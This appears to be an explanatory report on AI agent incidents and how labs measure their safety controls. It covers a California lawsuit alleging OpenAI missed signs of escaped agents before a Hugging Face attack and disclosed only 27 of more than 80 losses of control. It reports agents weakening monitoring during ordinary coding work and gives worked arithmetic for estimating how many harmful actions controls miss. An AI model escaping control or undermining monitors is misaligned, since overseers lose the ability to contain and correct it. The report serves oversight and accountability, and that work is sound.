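CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. Those 80 are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has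 ruled on any of the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state's numbers are right, a count based on public reports would include only about a third of the incidents, and comparing companies by such counts would make those that disclose more look worse.

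Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI both turned off filters that customers would normally have, and both gave agents tasks that were, or seemed, impossible. OpenAI's main model was a research prototype trained for persistence, and some agents had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's products allow. The rate of misconduct in these tests could therefore be much higher than a typical customer would see. But the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were doing ordinary coding work, so the problem is not limited to hacking tests.

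The July incident is good evidence about OpenAI's network isolation, security alerts and staff decisions, which were all in use, but it doesn't show that reasoning monitors or action reviewers fail, because neither was running. OpenAI's later tests suggest that both would have helped, but the company has not said how many false alarms they would raise across ordinary research. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active in future incidents and to look for the causes in training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

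### Publishing both blocked and missed actions

Companies could correct much of this bias by reporting both what their controls blocked and what they missed. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A customer would also need to know how often each happens.

Anthropic's error rates for auto mode in Claude Code come close to this because they cover both missed violations and wrongly blocked calls. But Anthropic measured the two rates on separate samples, and the sample for missed violations consisted of 52 real violations that someone had noticed. The rates don't show how many harmful actions the classifier stopped and how many it let through in the same month of use.

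To find out what share of harmful actions its controls miss, a company would have to audit a random sample of the actions they allowed, as well as those they blocked. Suppose the controls allow 1,000,000 actions in a month and block 2,000. Reviewers read 5,000 of the allowed actions and find 2 harmful ones, which implies about 400 in the month. They also find that 1,500 of the blocked actions were harmful, so the controls missed about 400 of 1,900 harmful actions, or 21%. With only two harmful actions in the sample of allowed actions, the true number missed could be from about 50 to 1,400, so the company would need to read far more than 5,000 actions to report a useful rate.
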